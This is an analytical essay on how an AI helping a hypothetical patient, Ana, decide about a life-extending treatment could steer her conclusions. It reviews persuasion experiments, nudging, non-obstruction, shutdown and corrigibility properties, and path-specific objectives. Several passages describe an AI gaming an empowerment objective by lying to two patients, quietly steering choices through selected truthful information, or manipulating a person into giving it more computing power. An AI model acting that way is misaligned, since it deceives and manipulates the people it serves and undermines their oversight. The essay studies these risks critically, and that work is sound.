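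An AI that offers information has to distinguish informing people from tampering with them, and a measure of power isn't enough to do this. Heitzig and Potham warn that their AI might give people false beliefs about how others will behave if the truth would make everyone less able to reach their goals. They suggest adding a penalty to discourage such lies. But true information can be just as difficult. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about its effects might call it brainwashing, but would call it an insight after reading it. One test is to treat an influence as suspect if it would have worked whatever its content, as with a speaker who could convince you of anything. But most people would have become attached to whatever town they grew up in, so their attachment fails this test even though it doesn't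 seem sinister. The novel passes, because it changes readers through what it says. If a former patient wrote a memoir that led nearly every reader to accept the treatment, an AI could not decide whether to show it to Ana without some view of which changes of mind are improvements.

It would also need to know which later version of Ana still speaks for her. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes the general difficulty as finding a stable standard of well-being when the preferences that set it change. Christiano's proposal to multiply hourly scores relies on Ana to judge who she has become, but she makes each judgement by the standards she has at the time.

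Someone must also decide when she has finished reflecting. An AI that acts as soon as she answers favours her current preferences, while one that waits to see whether her answer lasts favours the preferences she has after longer reflection. She can take back a refusal while the treatment would still work, but she can't take back an acceptance, so the AI could respect a refusal and keep the treatment available. Eventually, though, she will be too old for the treatment, and a refusal will then be final too.

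A more basic reason to doubt that process-based help avoids idealization is that giving Ana time and facts assumes people decide better with them. Norlin reports that Rosati herself wrote of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Process-based help tries to create something like these conditions in real life. This idealization is modest, and Ana can refuse the extra time or the facts. She could not do so if an AI acted on a prediction of what she would want under those conditions.

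### Letting Ana decide how to reflect

An AI could avoid imposing even this much by following Ana's own view of how to reflect. If she wants to talk to her sister before she reads any statistics, the AI arranges that.

But Ana may have no settled view of how to reflect, or several that conflict. Asking how she would want to settle this if she reflected well doesn't help, because she hasn't settled what counts as reflecting well. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that disagrees about voting procedures to vote on them using the best procedure. It also isn't enough that Ana would endorse a way of reflecting afterwards, because someone who brainwashed her into wanting only paperclips could probably make her grateful for the brainwashing too.

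Adding more checks doesn't end the regress. Someone might define Carlsmith's values as whatever ten copies of him would conclude after a thousand years of thought, with another ten copies checking every step. Carlsmith would then ask why the definition didn't use a hundred copies and a billion years.

The regress is very damaging to a theory that defines Ana's good as the result of an ideal procedure. Unless the series of checks ends or converges, the procedure has no result, and the theory leaves her good undefined. The regress matters much less to Ana herself. It shows that her starting point has no ultimate justification, but that is true of everyone who makes a decision. She can start by calling her sister without first proving that this is the best way to start, and if the conversation goes badly, she can try something else.

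It also gives an AI a reason to keep listening to Ana. Carlsmith points out that if someone learns that their favourite way of reflecting would make them give up something they cherish, they can treat this as a reason to doubt the method. Ana would have no chance to do so if an AI asked for her method once and then ran it to the end.

The regress becomes harmful when an early step prevents any later correction, as with Wei Dai's believer, who wants to become permanently certain before thinking any further. The believer thinks this is the right way to reflect. An AI that refuses to help applies a standard the believer doesn't share, namely that conclusions deserve more weight if the person can still revise them. Most people would probably accept that standard, but it is still part of an idealization.

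### Detecting tampering and hearing objections

Christiano responds to worries about tampering by arguing that an AI, or the people overseeing it, can detect tampering without resolving what someone ultimately wants. This is often true. An election official can recognize a stolen ballot box without knowing which candidate deserves to win. Drugging Ana, threatening her and forging her medical records would count as tampering on nearly any view of good reflection, so an AI can rule them out without choosing between those views.

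People who agree about drugs and forgery can still disagree about the memoir, so Christiano's claim holds for the worst interference but not for all of it. Helping people choose still has a considerable advantage over coherent extrapolated volition, which has to settle such questions wherever it acts on a prediction. An overseer who is unsure about the memoir can leave it on the shelf with the other books and let Ana find it or not.

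Another advantage of actual reflection is that a living person can object. If an AI misunderstands what Ana means by "temperament" and funds the wrong research, she can tell it. A simulated Ana built on the same misunderstanding might approve of the research, and nobody would notice the mistake. But people object only to what they notice. Sharma and colleagues found that users still approved of conversations in which they had adopted false beliefs. Ana is therefore more likely to object to a helper's obvious errors than to a slow change in her own standards.

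### What hypothetical reflection does better

Living people are also poor at the reflection these proposals ask of them. Ana may get tired of the subject after two years, give in to her children because she hates arguing, or die at 85 before she settles the question. A model could instead predict what she would conclude with endless patience and without her children there to argue. Carlsmith often consults an imaginary ghost of himself that has unlimited time and energy and can travel anywhere to see the effects of his actions. He trusts it partly because it is not much smarter than he is.

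Actual reflection can go badly wrong for whole societies too. Arbital considers asking an AI to predict what civilizations would think in a thousand years, but rejects the idea because the AI's own influence would affect the answer, and if the AI did nothing, people might have "accidentally blissed themselves out" while trying to modify their brains. Someone who defines the right answer as whatever people actually conclude would have to accept that result.

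These are serious points in favour of hypothetical reflection, but removing the flaws of real deliberation requires deciding what counts as a flaw. Ana's children might be wearing her down, or they might know her better than she knows herself. She might be tired of the question because she has already answered it. The more of these supposed flaws a designer removes from the simulation, the more of the idealization the designer has to choose.

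An AI could instead show Ana its predictions and let her decide how much they matter. Carlsmith suggests treating hypothetical selves this way, as possible advisers without final authority. This seems better than either approach alone for someone short of time, and it would help people who can already understand their later selves' reasons. Ana would still refuse, though, so the AI would have to decide whether to accept her refusal.

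### A scale from empowerment to goal inference

Heitzig and Potham's suggestion of weighting each goal by how likely the person is to have it offers a middle ground. With weights, the formula for goal-attainment power becomes:

*I*(*s*) = log₂ Σ_g *w*_g *C*_g(*s*)^ζ

Here *w*_g is the current weight on goal *g*, and the weights add up to 1. Equal weights give pure empowerment, and a weight of 1 on a single goal gives an ordinary assistant.

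For example, Ana might want to grow old as she is, to live for centuries with the new temperament, or to live for centuries with her own. The AI can fund home care or medical research, but not both. With home care, her chances of achieving these three goals are 90%, 50% and 10%. With research, they are 50%, 90% and 70%. The table shows the weighted sum for each project with ζ = 2. The figures are invented for illustration.

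| Weight on growing old as she is (the rest split equally) | Home care | Research | The AI funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (all goals equal) | 0.36 | 0.52 | Research |
| 50% | 0.47 | 0.45 | Home care |
| 80% | 0.67 | 0.33 | Home care |
| 100% | 0.81 | 0.25 | Home care |

The AI switches to home care once the weight on growing old passes about 48%. It would then give up the project that could have kept all three goals achievable, because of a guess that is about as likely to be wrong as right. Home care might still be correct if Ana's mind were made up. But the AI will favour her present self if it learns its weights from what she does at 60, when she refuses the treatment, and the person she might become if it learns them from predictions of what she will want at 110.

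Heitzig and Potham suggest adjusting how fast the AI learns about goals and how fast it unlearns. They don't give a rule for unlearning, but one possibility is to move every weight a tenth of the way back towards equality each year. An AI that had put 80% on growing old and then learned nothing new would return to funding research after eleven years. Unlearning is attractive for someone who may change her mind, but eleven years is a long time at Ana's age. Someone also has to set the rate.

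The middle ground is only a proposal so far, but the scale is useful even as an idea. It shows that an AI that declines to guess what people want still takes a position on the scale, at the end where every goal on the list counts equally. Treating goals this way is reasonable at first with a stranger, but it would be odd to continue with someone who has spent years explaining what she cares about.

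### How much of the choice remains

As long as both answers are open to Ana, an AI that gives process-based help does not have to choose between the woman of 60 and the woman of 110. It can bring her facts, pay for research and keep her well without knowing which woman has the better judgement. This may be enough for most people and most decisions, because few decisions depend on who the person will be in fifty years.

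Some of the choice moves from the person to the designer, who has to set the list of goals, the starting weights and the discount factors before Ana uses the AI. The same settings may apply to millions of other people, whereas coherent extrapolated volition would at least start from a model of her mind. A mistake in the designer's settings does less damage than a mistake in that model, because it affects what Ana can easily do and not what the AI assumes she wants. But she is also less likely to find out about the settings and complain.

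Helping people choose still assumes that drugs and forgeries don't count as reflection, that time and accurate information improve reflection, and that people should stay able to change their minds. This idealization is far smaller than the one an AI would need to say what Ana's values are, and people who disagree about values can accept it much more easily. So the conclusion should be that process-based help still needs an idealization, but a smaller one, and can put off the hardest part of the choice.

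The hardest part for Ana comes on the last day the treatment would work. If she still refuses and the AI accepts her answer, it gives her present judgement priority over the judgement she would have reached with more time. The AI has good reasons to do this, since she asked for help and will live with the result, but they are reasons for preferring one idealization of Ana to another.

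## How the choice of what to supply steers the conclusion

An AI that helps Ana decide will have influenced her long before the last day the treatment would work. Suppose it arranges for her to meet patients who took the treatment and are mostly glad they did, and families of people who refused it, who describe good last years and peaceful deaths. Everyone tells the truth, but she has to meet one group first, and that may affect how she listens to the other.

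The worry can be set out as an argument:

1. Attention, time and money are limited, so the AI has to select what Ana receives and in what order.
2. What she concludes depends on that selection.
3. A sufficiently capable AI can predict what she would conclude from each selection.
4. So in selecting what to supply, the AI chooses her conclusion, even if it never tells her anything false.

An AI can hardly avoid selecting what Ana hears. If 10,000 treated patients had each recorded a ten-minute interview, she would need about 1,667 hours to hear them all, or roughly ten months of full-time listening. The AI could let her search the whole archive, but the ranking of the results would largely determine what she heard. If it answered only the questions she asked, she would do more of the selecting, but every answer would still omit most of what is true. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which studied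 people writing with an opinionated AI assistant, points out that any assistant has to choose "which framings, examples, or arguments to present".

### Whether the order stops mattering

An ideal reasoner reaches the same conclusion whatever order the evidence comes in. Suppose Ana starts equally likely to accept or refuse. The patients' accounts triple the odds that she accepts, and the families' accounts divide them by three. She ends at even odds whichever group she meets first.

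Suppose that the first group she meets makes her slightly suspicious of the second, so that the second group's accounts change the odds by a factor of only 1.73 (the square root of three). Her chance of accepting is then 63% if she meets the patients first and 37% if she meets the families first.

She could correct this by going back to the first group with the second group's points in mind. With enough reflection of this kind, she might reach the same conclusion whichever group she talked to first. But early conversations also affect whom she talks to later. If she likes the patients, she may join their discussion group and meet more of them.

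Pólya's urn is a simple mathematical model of this process. Ana starts with one contact in each group. The chance that her next conversation is with a patient equals the patients' share of her contacts and conversations so far. In the long run that share settles somewhere between 0% and 100%, with every value equally likely at the start. Her picture of the matter would then seem stable to her, wherever the share had settled. If her first conversation is with a patient, the patients' expected long-run share rises from a half to two thirds. The model exaggerates the problem, because real people can notice that they have heard mostly from one side, but it does show that reflection can become stable without reaching the same answer each time.

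Critics raised a similar objection to coherent extrapolated volition. The order in which someone hears arguments, and even their mood at the time, may determine which arguments they come to trust, so small accidents could lead a long reflection to different conclusions. Defenders replied that the AI should act only where those conclusions agree. Some added that sensible reflection could have many good results, so it might not matter much which one people reached.

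An AI giving process-based help can't simply hold back where Ana's possible reflections disagree, because she has to meet somebody first, and the order in which she meets people can affect what she concludes. The suggestion that many results would be good is more useful to the AI. If Ana were choosing between two pleasant towns to live in, it would hardly matter that the order happened to settle the question. This is harder to accept when the question is whether she dies in thirty years or lives for centuries with a different temperament.

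### Foreseeing a conclusion and aiming at it

The AI could predict Ana's conclusion without using that prediction to choose what to supply. Similarly, a librarian who shelves novels alphabetically by author may know that readers borrow more books from the first few shelves. The librarian foresees that this will help authors whose names begin with A, but isn't trying to promote them.

One way to tell the difference is to ask what the AI would have done if it had predicted the opposite. Suppose it introduces Ana to the patients first because they are available this week. If it would have done so even when it expected this order to make her refuse, it wasn't aiming at her acceptance. By this test, the argument's conclusion is true only in the sense that the AI makes a choice it knows will affect what Ana concludes, which need not mean choosing her conclusion.

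This distinction matters because an AI with an aim can search for the selection that achieves it. Suppose the effects of different selections of people and articles on Ana's chance of accepting are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. An AI that picks a selection for unrelated reasons won't change her chance on average. But even if everything the people and articles tell her is true, an AI trying to get her to accept will find a selection that raises her chance by about 16 points if it compares 1,000 selections, and by about 24 points if it compares a million.

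Still, an AI that only foresees the result bears some responsibility for it. If it knows that meeting the patients first will probably settle the matter, it needs a better reason to go ahead than that they were free on Tuesday. Training could also give it an aim that nobody intended. Developers often train AI systems with a preference model, a program that scores possible answers. Sharma and colleagues found that even a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave higher scores to answers more likely to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. An assistant trained to earn high scores could learn to supply what pleases Ana, and so favour whichever conclusion is more comfortable to hear about.

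An AI's selection isn't neutral even when the AI can't predict Ana's conclusion. The AI can't aim at a conclusion precisely, but its selection still affects her. It may also be able to predict the effect on a large group. If it advises a million patients and knows that introducing them to treated patients first raises acceptance by two percentage points, it can expect 20,000 more people to accept, without knowing whether Ana will be one of them.

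### Choice architecture

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known argument that no presentation is neutral. In *Nudge* (2008), they describe a school cafeteria director who finds that the arrangement of the food affects what children eat. She has to put the food somewhere. She could arrange it to make the children best off, arrange it at random, or try to match what they would choose on their own. Thaler and Sunstein point out that the last option is harder than it sounds, because what the children choose depends on the arrangement. They call the design of such settings "choice architecture". A nudge is a feature of the setting that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or making it much more expensive.

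Ana's AI is in the same position as the director. It can't find out which group she would have met first "on her own" if she would have met neither without its help.

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch replied in 2010 that influencing people by accident differs from doing so on purpose, and that someone need not always be deliberately shaping people's choices just because some arrangement always affects them. They were particularly concerned about nudges that exploit flaws in people's decision-making, since these reduce people's control over their own deliberation. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the lack of a neutral arrangement as permission to pick whichever one produces the best result, but it is less helpful to someone who has to pick an arrangement and can foresee the effects of each.

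The evidence that how options are arranged affects what people choose is weaker than the popularity of nudging suggests. *The effectiveness of nudging*, a 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues, covered more than 200 studies with over two million participants and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which researchers usually describe as small to medium. Later that year, Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data to correct for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successful experiments and leave out failures. They estimated an effect of 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14.

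Some nudges can work well even if many don't and the average effect is near zero. But that average is evidence against the idea that any change in presentation will influence people a lot. An ordinary adviser who gives little thought to the order of Ana's meetings may not influence her much. The steering argument is most worrying for an AI that can identify the unusual arrangements that would work on her.

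### AI systems that try to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how far current AI systems can change people's opinions, in experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

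Models that focused on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than one point. The researchers estimated that the best combination of the methods they tested would move people by 15.9 points on average.

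The more persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce less accurate claims. With one version of GPT-4o, raters judged 62% of claims accurate when it concentrated on information and 78% when it used other strategies. But the false claims don't seem to be what made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its accuracy fell but it didn't become more persuasive. That supports the claim that an honest AI could steer people, because the number of claims on one side mattered more than whether they were false.

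*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people over 18,978 conversations. Elite competitive debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win bonuses of up to £1,000, but the AI still moved people by 4.6 points more. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length, written at human speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did only as well as debaters who had trained against it. Whether people felt that a persuader had made things up had almost no relationship with how many of its claims were wrong.

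Among participants who returned five to ten months later, the AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A shift in opinion may also fail to change what someone does. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which measured both support for real petitions and people's behaviour, cites evidence that an AI's effects on attitudes and on actions can be uncorrelated. Ana's opinion of the treatment could therefore shift by ten points without changing her decision.

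These participants talked with a chatbot that argued openly about a topic the researchers had chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to quiet steering. They built a general-purpose chatbot, had 3,160 Americans use it for four weeks, and then randomly divided them into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

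| Form of persuasion | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly income (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert arguments | 0.034 | 1 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. This rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations among people whom the covert arguments did reach. A median of 54 words about basic income in a conversation on something else is much weaker exposure than a full discussion. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

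This is good evidence against the idea that a company can easily change people's minds by adding a secret instruction to a chatbot. It is less reassuring about Ana, because she will bring up the treatment herself and talk about it at length. In another test, closer to her situation, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that was either balanced or quietly favourable. The favourable chatbot moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later.

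### Influence when nobody asks for persuasion

An assistant can also shift people's opinions when they simply want to learn some history. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) examined this effect. According to the press release *AI biases can influence people's perception of history* (2026), 1,912 participants read summaries of a 1919 general strike and a 1968 student protest, written by GPT-4o or taken from Wikipedia. Accurate AI summaries changed people's opinions even when nobody had asked for persuasion. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Karell, the senior author, called the effects modest but thought they could compound for someone who often consults a chatbot.

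Summaries can affect purchases too. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original, because the summaries made the reviews sound more positive.

How a summary arranges facts may matter more than what it leaves out. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested language models on 160 scenarios, each with three true facts in favour of a decision and three against. The models summarized the facts once neutrally and once for an institution with a goal, such as a university that wanted more students. The goal hardly changed which facts they included. But it raised the share of pairs in which a favourable fact came before an unfavourable one by 4 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. All the models also used more favourable language.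 For example, a maximum cost of $8,900 might become "just $8,900".

Giannouris and colleagues measured the summaries but not what readers concluded from them, so the experiment doesn't show how much these changes matter. It does show that a model with a goal will alter order and emphasis without anyone telling it to. If a clinic that sold the treatment ran Ana's assistant, she might receive every relevant fact and still get a slanted account.

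Writing with an assistant has a similar effect. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public questions, some with an assistant whose suggested completions favoured one side. Afterwards, the attitudes of those who had this assistant had moved towards its position. The topics included the death penalty and whether people convicted of serious crimes should be able to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

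If Ana uses an assistant to explain her thinking to her family, it could make her sound more certain than she is. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,939 people write political paragraphs with and without AI help, and 11,091 others judge the writers. Writers seemed more opinionated when they had AI help. They objected to many of the false impressions the AI's text gave of them, but still preferred that text when they knew about the distortions. If Ana sends a letter that sounds like a firm decision, her family may treat it as one, and she may find it awkward to keep thinking it over.

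### Handing over judgement

People sometimes ask an AI to decide for them, which gives it more influence than any choice of articles would. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations and found a severe form of this in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 of them, where users systematically handed over moral judgements with statements like "I only trust your ethical guidance". About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and 5% of those about health, had at least a moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

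Users who sought moral verdicts usually asked for them directly and rarely pushed back. Sharma and colleagues found no conversation in their sample that showed a user adopting a value judgement at odds with their own values. This is weak reassurance, because the researchers could detect such a case only if the user recognized the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation. Among conversations that users chose to rate, potentially distorting ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the AI, its users or the kind of people giving ratings had changed.

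Relying on an AI isn't always a loss. Sharma and colleagues don't count it as disempowerment when someone can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. Ana could sensibly leave the survival statistics to an AI. It would be different if she asked it whether a calmer temperament was worth having and simply accepted the answer.

AI advice may also make it harder for Ana to remain undecided. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people could decline to answer questions. Those who could consult an AI declined less often, even when its advice was wrong and they had a financial reason to be accurate. For much of Ana's deliberation, "I don't know yet" will be the right answer, and an assistant that always offers a view could lead her to decide too soon.

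### What this implies about stronger systems

The experiments show that conversations with current AI systems can shift opinions by several points, that most of a single conversation's effect fades within a year, and that covert persuasion through occasional remarks does very little. None of them tested an AI that could predict a person's conclusions, or one that controlled whom they met and which options existed, so claims about such systems are inferences.

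Some evidence suggests that persuasion won't simply grow with capability. In the 2025 experiments, training a model with ten times the computing power was associated with about 1.6 points more persuasion, so a hundredfold increase would add only about 3.2. Tailoring messages to individuals helped little. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that psychology may limit how far anyone can be persuaded.

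But these estimates come from short conversations about public policy. An AI that advised Ana for years could repeat an influence before it faded, learn from her reactions, and introduce her to new friends whose influence didn't depend on the AI. The tailoring that added less than a point used a few facts about each person, such as their age, politics and initial opinion, and a long-term adviser would know far more. On the other hand, Ana would have years to notice a pattern and ask other people for advice. A much stronger system would probably have more influence than today's chatbots, but we can't tell from these experiments how much more.

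### Money and time

An AI could try to avoid these problems by giving Ana money and time without sharing its information. Money leaves more of the selection to her than a reading list does, but the amount still matters. Suppose help at home costs $60,000 a year and the treatment costs $500,000. A gift of $100,000 would make growing old more comfortable but wouldn't cover the treatment, while $600,000 would cover the treatment and a year of help. Neither gift comes with advice, but more people would probably refuse the treatment if they were given the smaller one.

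Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to divide money equally between people in most cases, which sounds neutral, but they make an exception when power rises steeply once someone has enough money. Suppose Ana and another patient could share $500,000, and each needs the whole amount to have a choice about treatment. If each gets half, both have 0 bits of power. If one gets everything, that person has 1 bit and the other has 0. With the inequality parameter ξ set to 1, the objective is higher if one of them gets everything. It doesn't determine which one, so the AI would have to choose whose options to expand.

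How much time an AI gives someone before asking for a decision can also affect the conclusion. If Ana's opinions changed like those of the participants who returned after five to ten months, a conversation that moved her by 13 points on the day would have an effect of only about 2 points by then. An AI that asked for her decision the same evening would therefore give its last conversation with her far more weight than one that waited until the following year. In the covert experiment, the estimated effect among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey was about three times the overall figure, although this comparison wasn't randomized.

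Waiting is usually the fairer policy, because passing moods and impressions have time to fade. But it isn't neutral for Ana, since the treatment may no longer work by the time she decides. How she spends the time also matters. If the AI frees her from work by becoming her main companion, she will have more time to think but fewer people to talk to about her choice.

### How an empowerment objective can reward manipulation

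So far, the AI has had no reason to prefer one conclusion. An AI that aims only to increase people's power would usually benefit from telling the truth, because people who understand their situation reach their goals more often. Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to provide useful information and teach skills. But *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* warns about a case in which false beliefs about what others will do make everyone more powerful, which would give the AI a reason to encourage those beliefs.

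Suppose researchers could develop a reversible dose of the treatment if both Ana and another patient, Ben, joined a demanding study. Each has two possible goals, to stay as they are or to get the reversible dose, and the AI's model treats these goals as equally likely. Staying as they are is always possible. Each would join only if they wanted the dose and thought the other had at least a 60% chance of joining.

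An honest AI can't get the study started. Even if everyone who wanted the dose joined, Ana and Ben would each see only a 50% chance of the other joining. Both know this, so neither joins, and neither can get the reversible dose. Each can attain only one goal, so each has log₂(1) = 0 bits of power.

Now suppose the AI tells each person that the other has a 90% chance of joining. Each will then join if they want the dose, which gives each a 50% chance of getting it if that is their goal. With ζ = 2, each has log₂(1 + 0.5²), or about 0.32 bits, of power. The AI has increased both people's power by lying to them. The measure doesn't reflect that each is now taking a gamble they would have refused at the true odds.

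The penalty that Heitzig and Potham suggest for such lies would grow with the gap between what people believe about one another's behaviour and the AI's own model of it. A large enough penalty would discourage the lie to Ana and Ben, and would also encourage the AI to share its model, including any mistakes in it. The penalty wouldn't cover influence over what people want.

With equal weights on every goal, their measure gives the AI no direct reason to change what Ana wants, because each goal counts the same whether or not she has it. This is an advantage of not estimating people's goals. The AI would have such a reason if the weights followed her apparent wishes and it considered future weights when planning. In the earlier example of funding home care or research, the score for home care rose with the weight on growing old as she is. An AI that had already funded home care could therefore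 improve its score by convincing Ana that she had always wanted to grow old.

Effective empowerment creates a different incentive, because a completely predictable choice adds nothing to it. An AI that maximized it for Ana alone would do best by keeping her undecided. Whenever she began to make up her mind, it could introduce her to someone with a moving and truthful account of the other choice. Averaging over many people with different goals weakens this incentive, but an AI that did keep Ana in doubt would look to her much like one that was being scrupulously fair.

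## Ways to limit an AI's influence on what people conclude

Ana can't tell from her conversations alone whether an AI is treating both sides fairly. Most proposed remedies therefore change what the AI aims for, or let other people and systems influence what she hears. Several also require the designer to know something about Ana that she hasn't yet worked out herself.

### Non-obstruction

In 2020 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, proposed judging an AI by whether switching it on makes people less able to get what they want. He called an AI non-obstructive for a set of goals *S* if

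*V*_P(on) ≥ *V*_P(off) for every goal *P* in *S*

A goal *P* assigns a value to each possible outcome. *V*_P(on) is the value that people pursuing *P* would attain on average with the AI on, given how well they would really act, and *V*_P(off) is the same value with it off. Turner suggested looking ahead a reasonable period, such as a year.

The condition doesn't require guessing which goal someone has, and it rules out a lot of manipulation without defining the term. If shoppers who ask an AI for help all end up with blue shoes, whatever they wanted at the start, the AI has obstructed everyone who wanted another colour. Or suppose that a woman who wants to grow old as she is has an 80% chance of doing so without the AI. An AI that talked every such woman into the treatment would reduce that chance to zero and violate the condition.

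An AI that manipulated fewer of these women could still meet the condition. If its home care raised the chance to 95%, it could talk 15% of them out of their goal and still leave the average at about 81%. The condition also does little to protect Ana, because she has no settled goal for the AI to draw her away from.

The comparison with the AI switched off depends on what else is happening in the world. Turner imagined a society that switches on a series of systems designed to maximize clicks, each of which makes people a little less able to pursue anything else. An AI switched on last can pass while barely helping, because people have already lost most of their autonomy. He therefore preferred to compare an AI with an earlier period, such as the early twenty-first century. The result also depends on which goals *S* includes. Some patients would rather never have had to choose, and any offer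 of treatment obstructs that goal. If *S* included that goal, the AI could not offer Ana the treatment at all.

### When useful news counts as obstruction

One critic objected that a strictly non-obstructive AI might have to withhold useful information. Suppose two goals currently look alike to people, so they would follow the same plan for either, even though it is excellent for the first goal and poor for the second. The AI could tell them about another plan that does 99% as well for the first goal and far better for the second. Anyone unsure which goal was really theirs would want to know about it. But if people switched to it, those with the first goal would end up 1% worse off than if the AI were switched off, which strict non-obstruction forbids.

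Ana could be in this position. She wants to keep her temperament and to go on caring about her family. At 60, these feel like one wish, and she would refuse the treatment to fulfil it. If researchers developed a version that changed her temperament very slightly and gave her another century with her family, a strictly non-obstructive AI might be unable to tell her about it.

Turner replied that he had meant non-obstruction as a way to understand why people want an AI they can correct, not as a rule for how an AI should choose its actions. The objection therefore barely weakens his own argument, but it matters to a designer who wants to use the condition as a safeguard.

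He also suggested allowing a small margin, and the critic agreed that this would deal with the likely cases. If the AI had to preserve only 98% of what people could attain without it, it could pass on the news. It still couldn't pass on news that reduced one goal by 5% and rescued another completely. Small losses could also build up if designers reset the comparison every year. An AI that used the whole margin each time could cut people's prospects for a goal by more than half in 35 years.

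The critic also considered judging the AI against what people could attain without it if they knew everything it knew. This would remove the AI's reason to hide information, but it would set an idealized standard of full information. The critic came to doubt this version because it assumes people have a competence they lack. An AI could pass even if it left them in a situation that only a perfectly informed person could handle.

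### Keeping the power to stop the AI

Non-obstruction is closely tied to people's power to switch an AI off, as Carey and Everitt proved in *Human Control* (2023). In their model, the AI acts, a person decides whether to ask it to shut down, and the AI responds. They define three properties:

- Obedience: if the person asks the AI to shut down, it always does, along with any other systems it has created.
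- Vigilance: the person asks for a shutdown whenever, given what they know, they should expect to be worse off if the AI continues. The AI has to act in a way that keeps them vigilant, so it can't rely on threats or concealment to stay on.
- Caution: shutting the AI down leaves the person, on average, no worse off than some neutral level.

An AI with all three properties leaves the person at or above the neutral level on average. The theorem about non-obstruction requires only obedience and vigilance, and states that an AI has both if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change in the person's goals and behaviour that leaves them vigilant. An AI that ignores instructions but works out for itself when to shut down doesn't meet this standard, because it would fail someone who changed their mind and wanted it to obey.

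These properties protect Ana's decision to switch the AI off much better than her decision about the treatment. Carey and Everitt point out that the AI could still influence someone's mood, preferences and other instructions, as long as it also did enough good. In their example, an AI cures cancer while manipulating a person into giving it more computing power. Ana's AI could cure her arthritis and also coax her towards the treatment, and she might still be right to leave it running. Non-obstruction also doesn't require caution, so an AI could satisfy it even after making itself indispensable to her.

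Vigilance and caution are hard to build in because both depend on what is really good for the person. A designer who could write that down could have the AI pursue it directly. The paper suggests approximations, such as training the AI to explain the consequences of its plans. Later formal work includes Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), on goals that give an AI no reason to avoid correction. Another example is Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, which scores deference, truthfulness and low impact separately from success at the task. Both mainly concern people's control over the AI, but Ana also needs protection from the AI's influence over her.

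### Removing the reward for changing someone's mind

An AI would have less reason to influence Ana if it gained nothing by doing so. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a way to train AI systems so that they gain nothing by influencing "delicate" parts of the world, such as preferences and political beliefs. Designers can't easily say what state these parts should be in, and deliberately influencing them could easily do harm.

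Let *Z* be the person's preferences, *a* the action the AI is considering, and ā some default action. An ordinary objective scores *a* by the reward *U*(*a*, *Z*_a), which includes whatever *a* does to the person's preferences. The path-specific objective uses

*U*(*a*, *Z*_ā)

where *Z*_ā is how the preferences would have developed under the default. The AI gets credit for what its action achieves, except for anything it achieves by changing the person.

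In the paper's simplest example, an AI is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short one earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary AI pushes the person into the water and collects the 10 points. The path-specific AI calculates the value of the short path as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path. Likewise, an AI trained this way wouldn't pressure Ana itself, but might go along with a decision her children had pressured her into.

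The method would also correct a fault in the weighted version of goal-attainment power. Under that version, an AI that has funded home care can be rewarded for persuading Ana to want to grow old. If the AI had to use the weights that would have developed without its persuasion, it would gain nothing by persuading her.

But someone has to choose the default. Farquhar and colleagues describe three options: imagine the AI following some trusted policy, use a rule for how preferences usually develop, or freeze preferences as they are now. Freezing them commits the AI to serving Ana as she is at 60. The other two options require a forecast of how she would have changed without the AI's influence. Over more than one step, experiments alone can't provide it, so the designer has to add assumptions or rely on a simulation.

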